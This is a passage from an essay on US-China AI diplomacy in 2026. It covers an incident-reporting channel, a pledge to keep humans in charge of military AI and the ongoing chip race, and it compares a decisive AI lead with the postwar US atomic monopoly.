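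Only the agreements between the United States and China directly involve a rival. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

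When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side put the agreement in a written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it.

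The promise to keep humans in charge probably demands little for now, because political leaders rarely want to give up command of their armed forces. It could become harder to keep if armies that waited for human decisions began to lose to armies that did not. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its adversaries. But even a state that kept the promise perfectly could still trample others, since a human could order it.

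The incident channel could help prevent an accident or misunderstanding from starting a war, and Patell and Guest think that regular diplomacy can reassure a rival that the other side's aims have not changed. But the channel does nothing to slow the competition for an AI lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, a measure that China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead."

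The arrangements also depend heavily on two men. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump, who had about two years left in office, told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

### Where the postwar comparison fails

For most of the postwar period, the Soviet Union could use nuclear weapons to retaliate against an American attack. A decisive AI advantage would by definition remove that protection. If such an advantage proves impossible, the postwar record will be a better guide to relations between nuclear powers, but those powers will also need an American promise less.

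The closest postwar precedent for a large AI lead is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not use them to force the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. But it had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a state would do with an advantage that nobody could counter.

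The United States also needed its allies. A leader in AI still needs allies, because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of the chips. This gives a few countries some influence over American policy, which they could lose if AI helped the United States build its own supply chain. Most other countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

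Postwar institutions also had decades to produce the slow changes in habits and expectations that Jervis described. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a country could pull far ahead within months or years, a new AI institution would have little time to produce such changes. The slower transition Mazarr describes would leave more time, though perhaps not decades.

In one respect, a state that leads in AI might be able to make better promises than the United States could after 1945, because it could build limits into its weapons. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that would fire only in response to an attack. These would be easy to deceive unless they could detect an attack very reliably, so a simpler limit might work better, such as making missiles disable themselves when they enter a rival's airspace. The United States already puts electronic locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorized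 use, but its government controls the codes. To reassure China, it would need a lock that it could not open or secretly replace, and China would need some way to check that it had not built other missiles without one.
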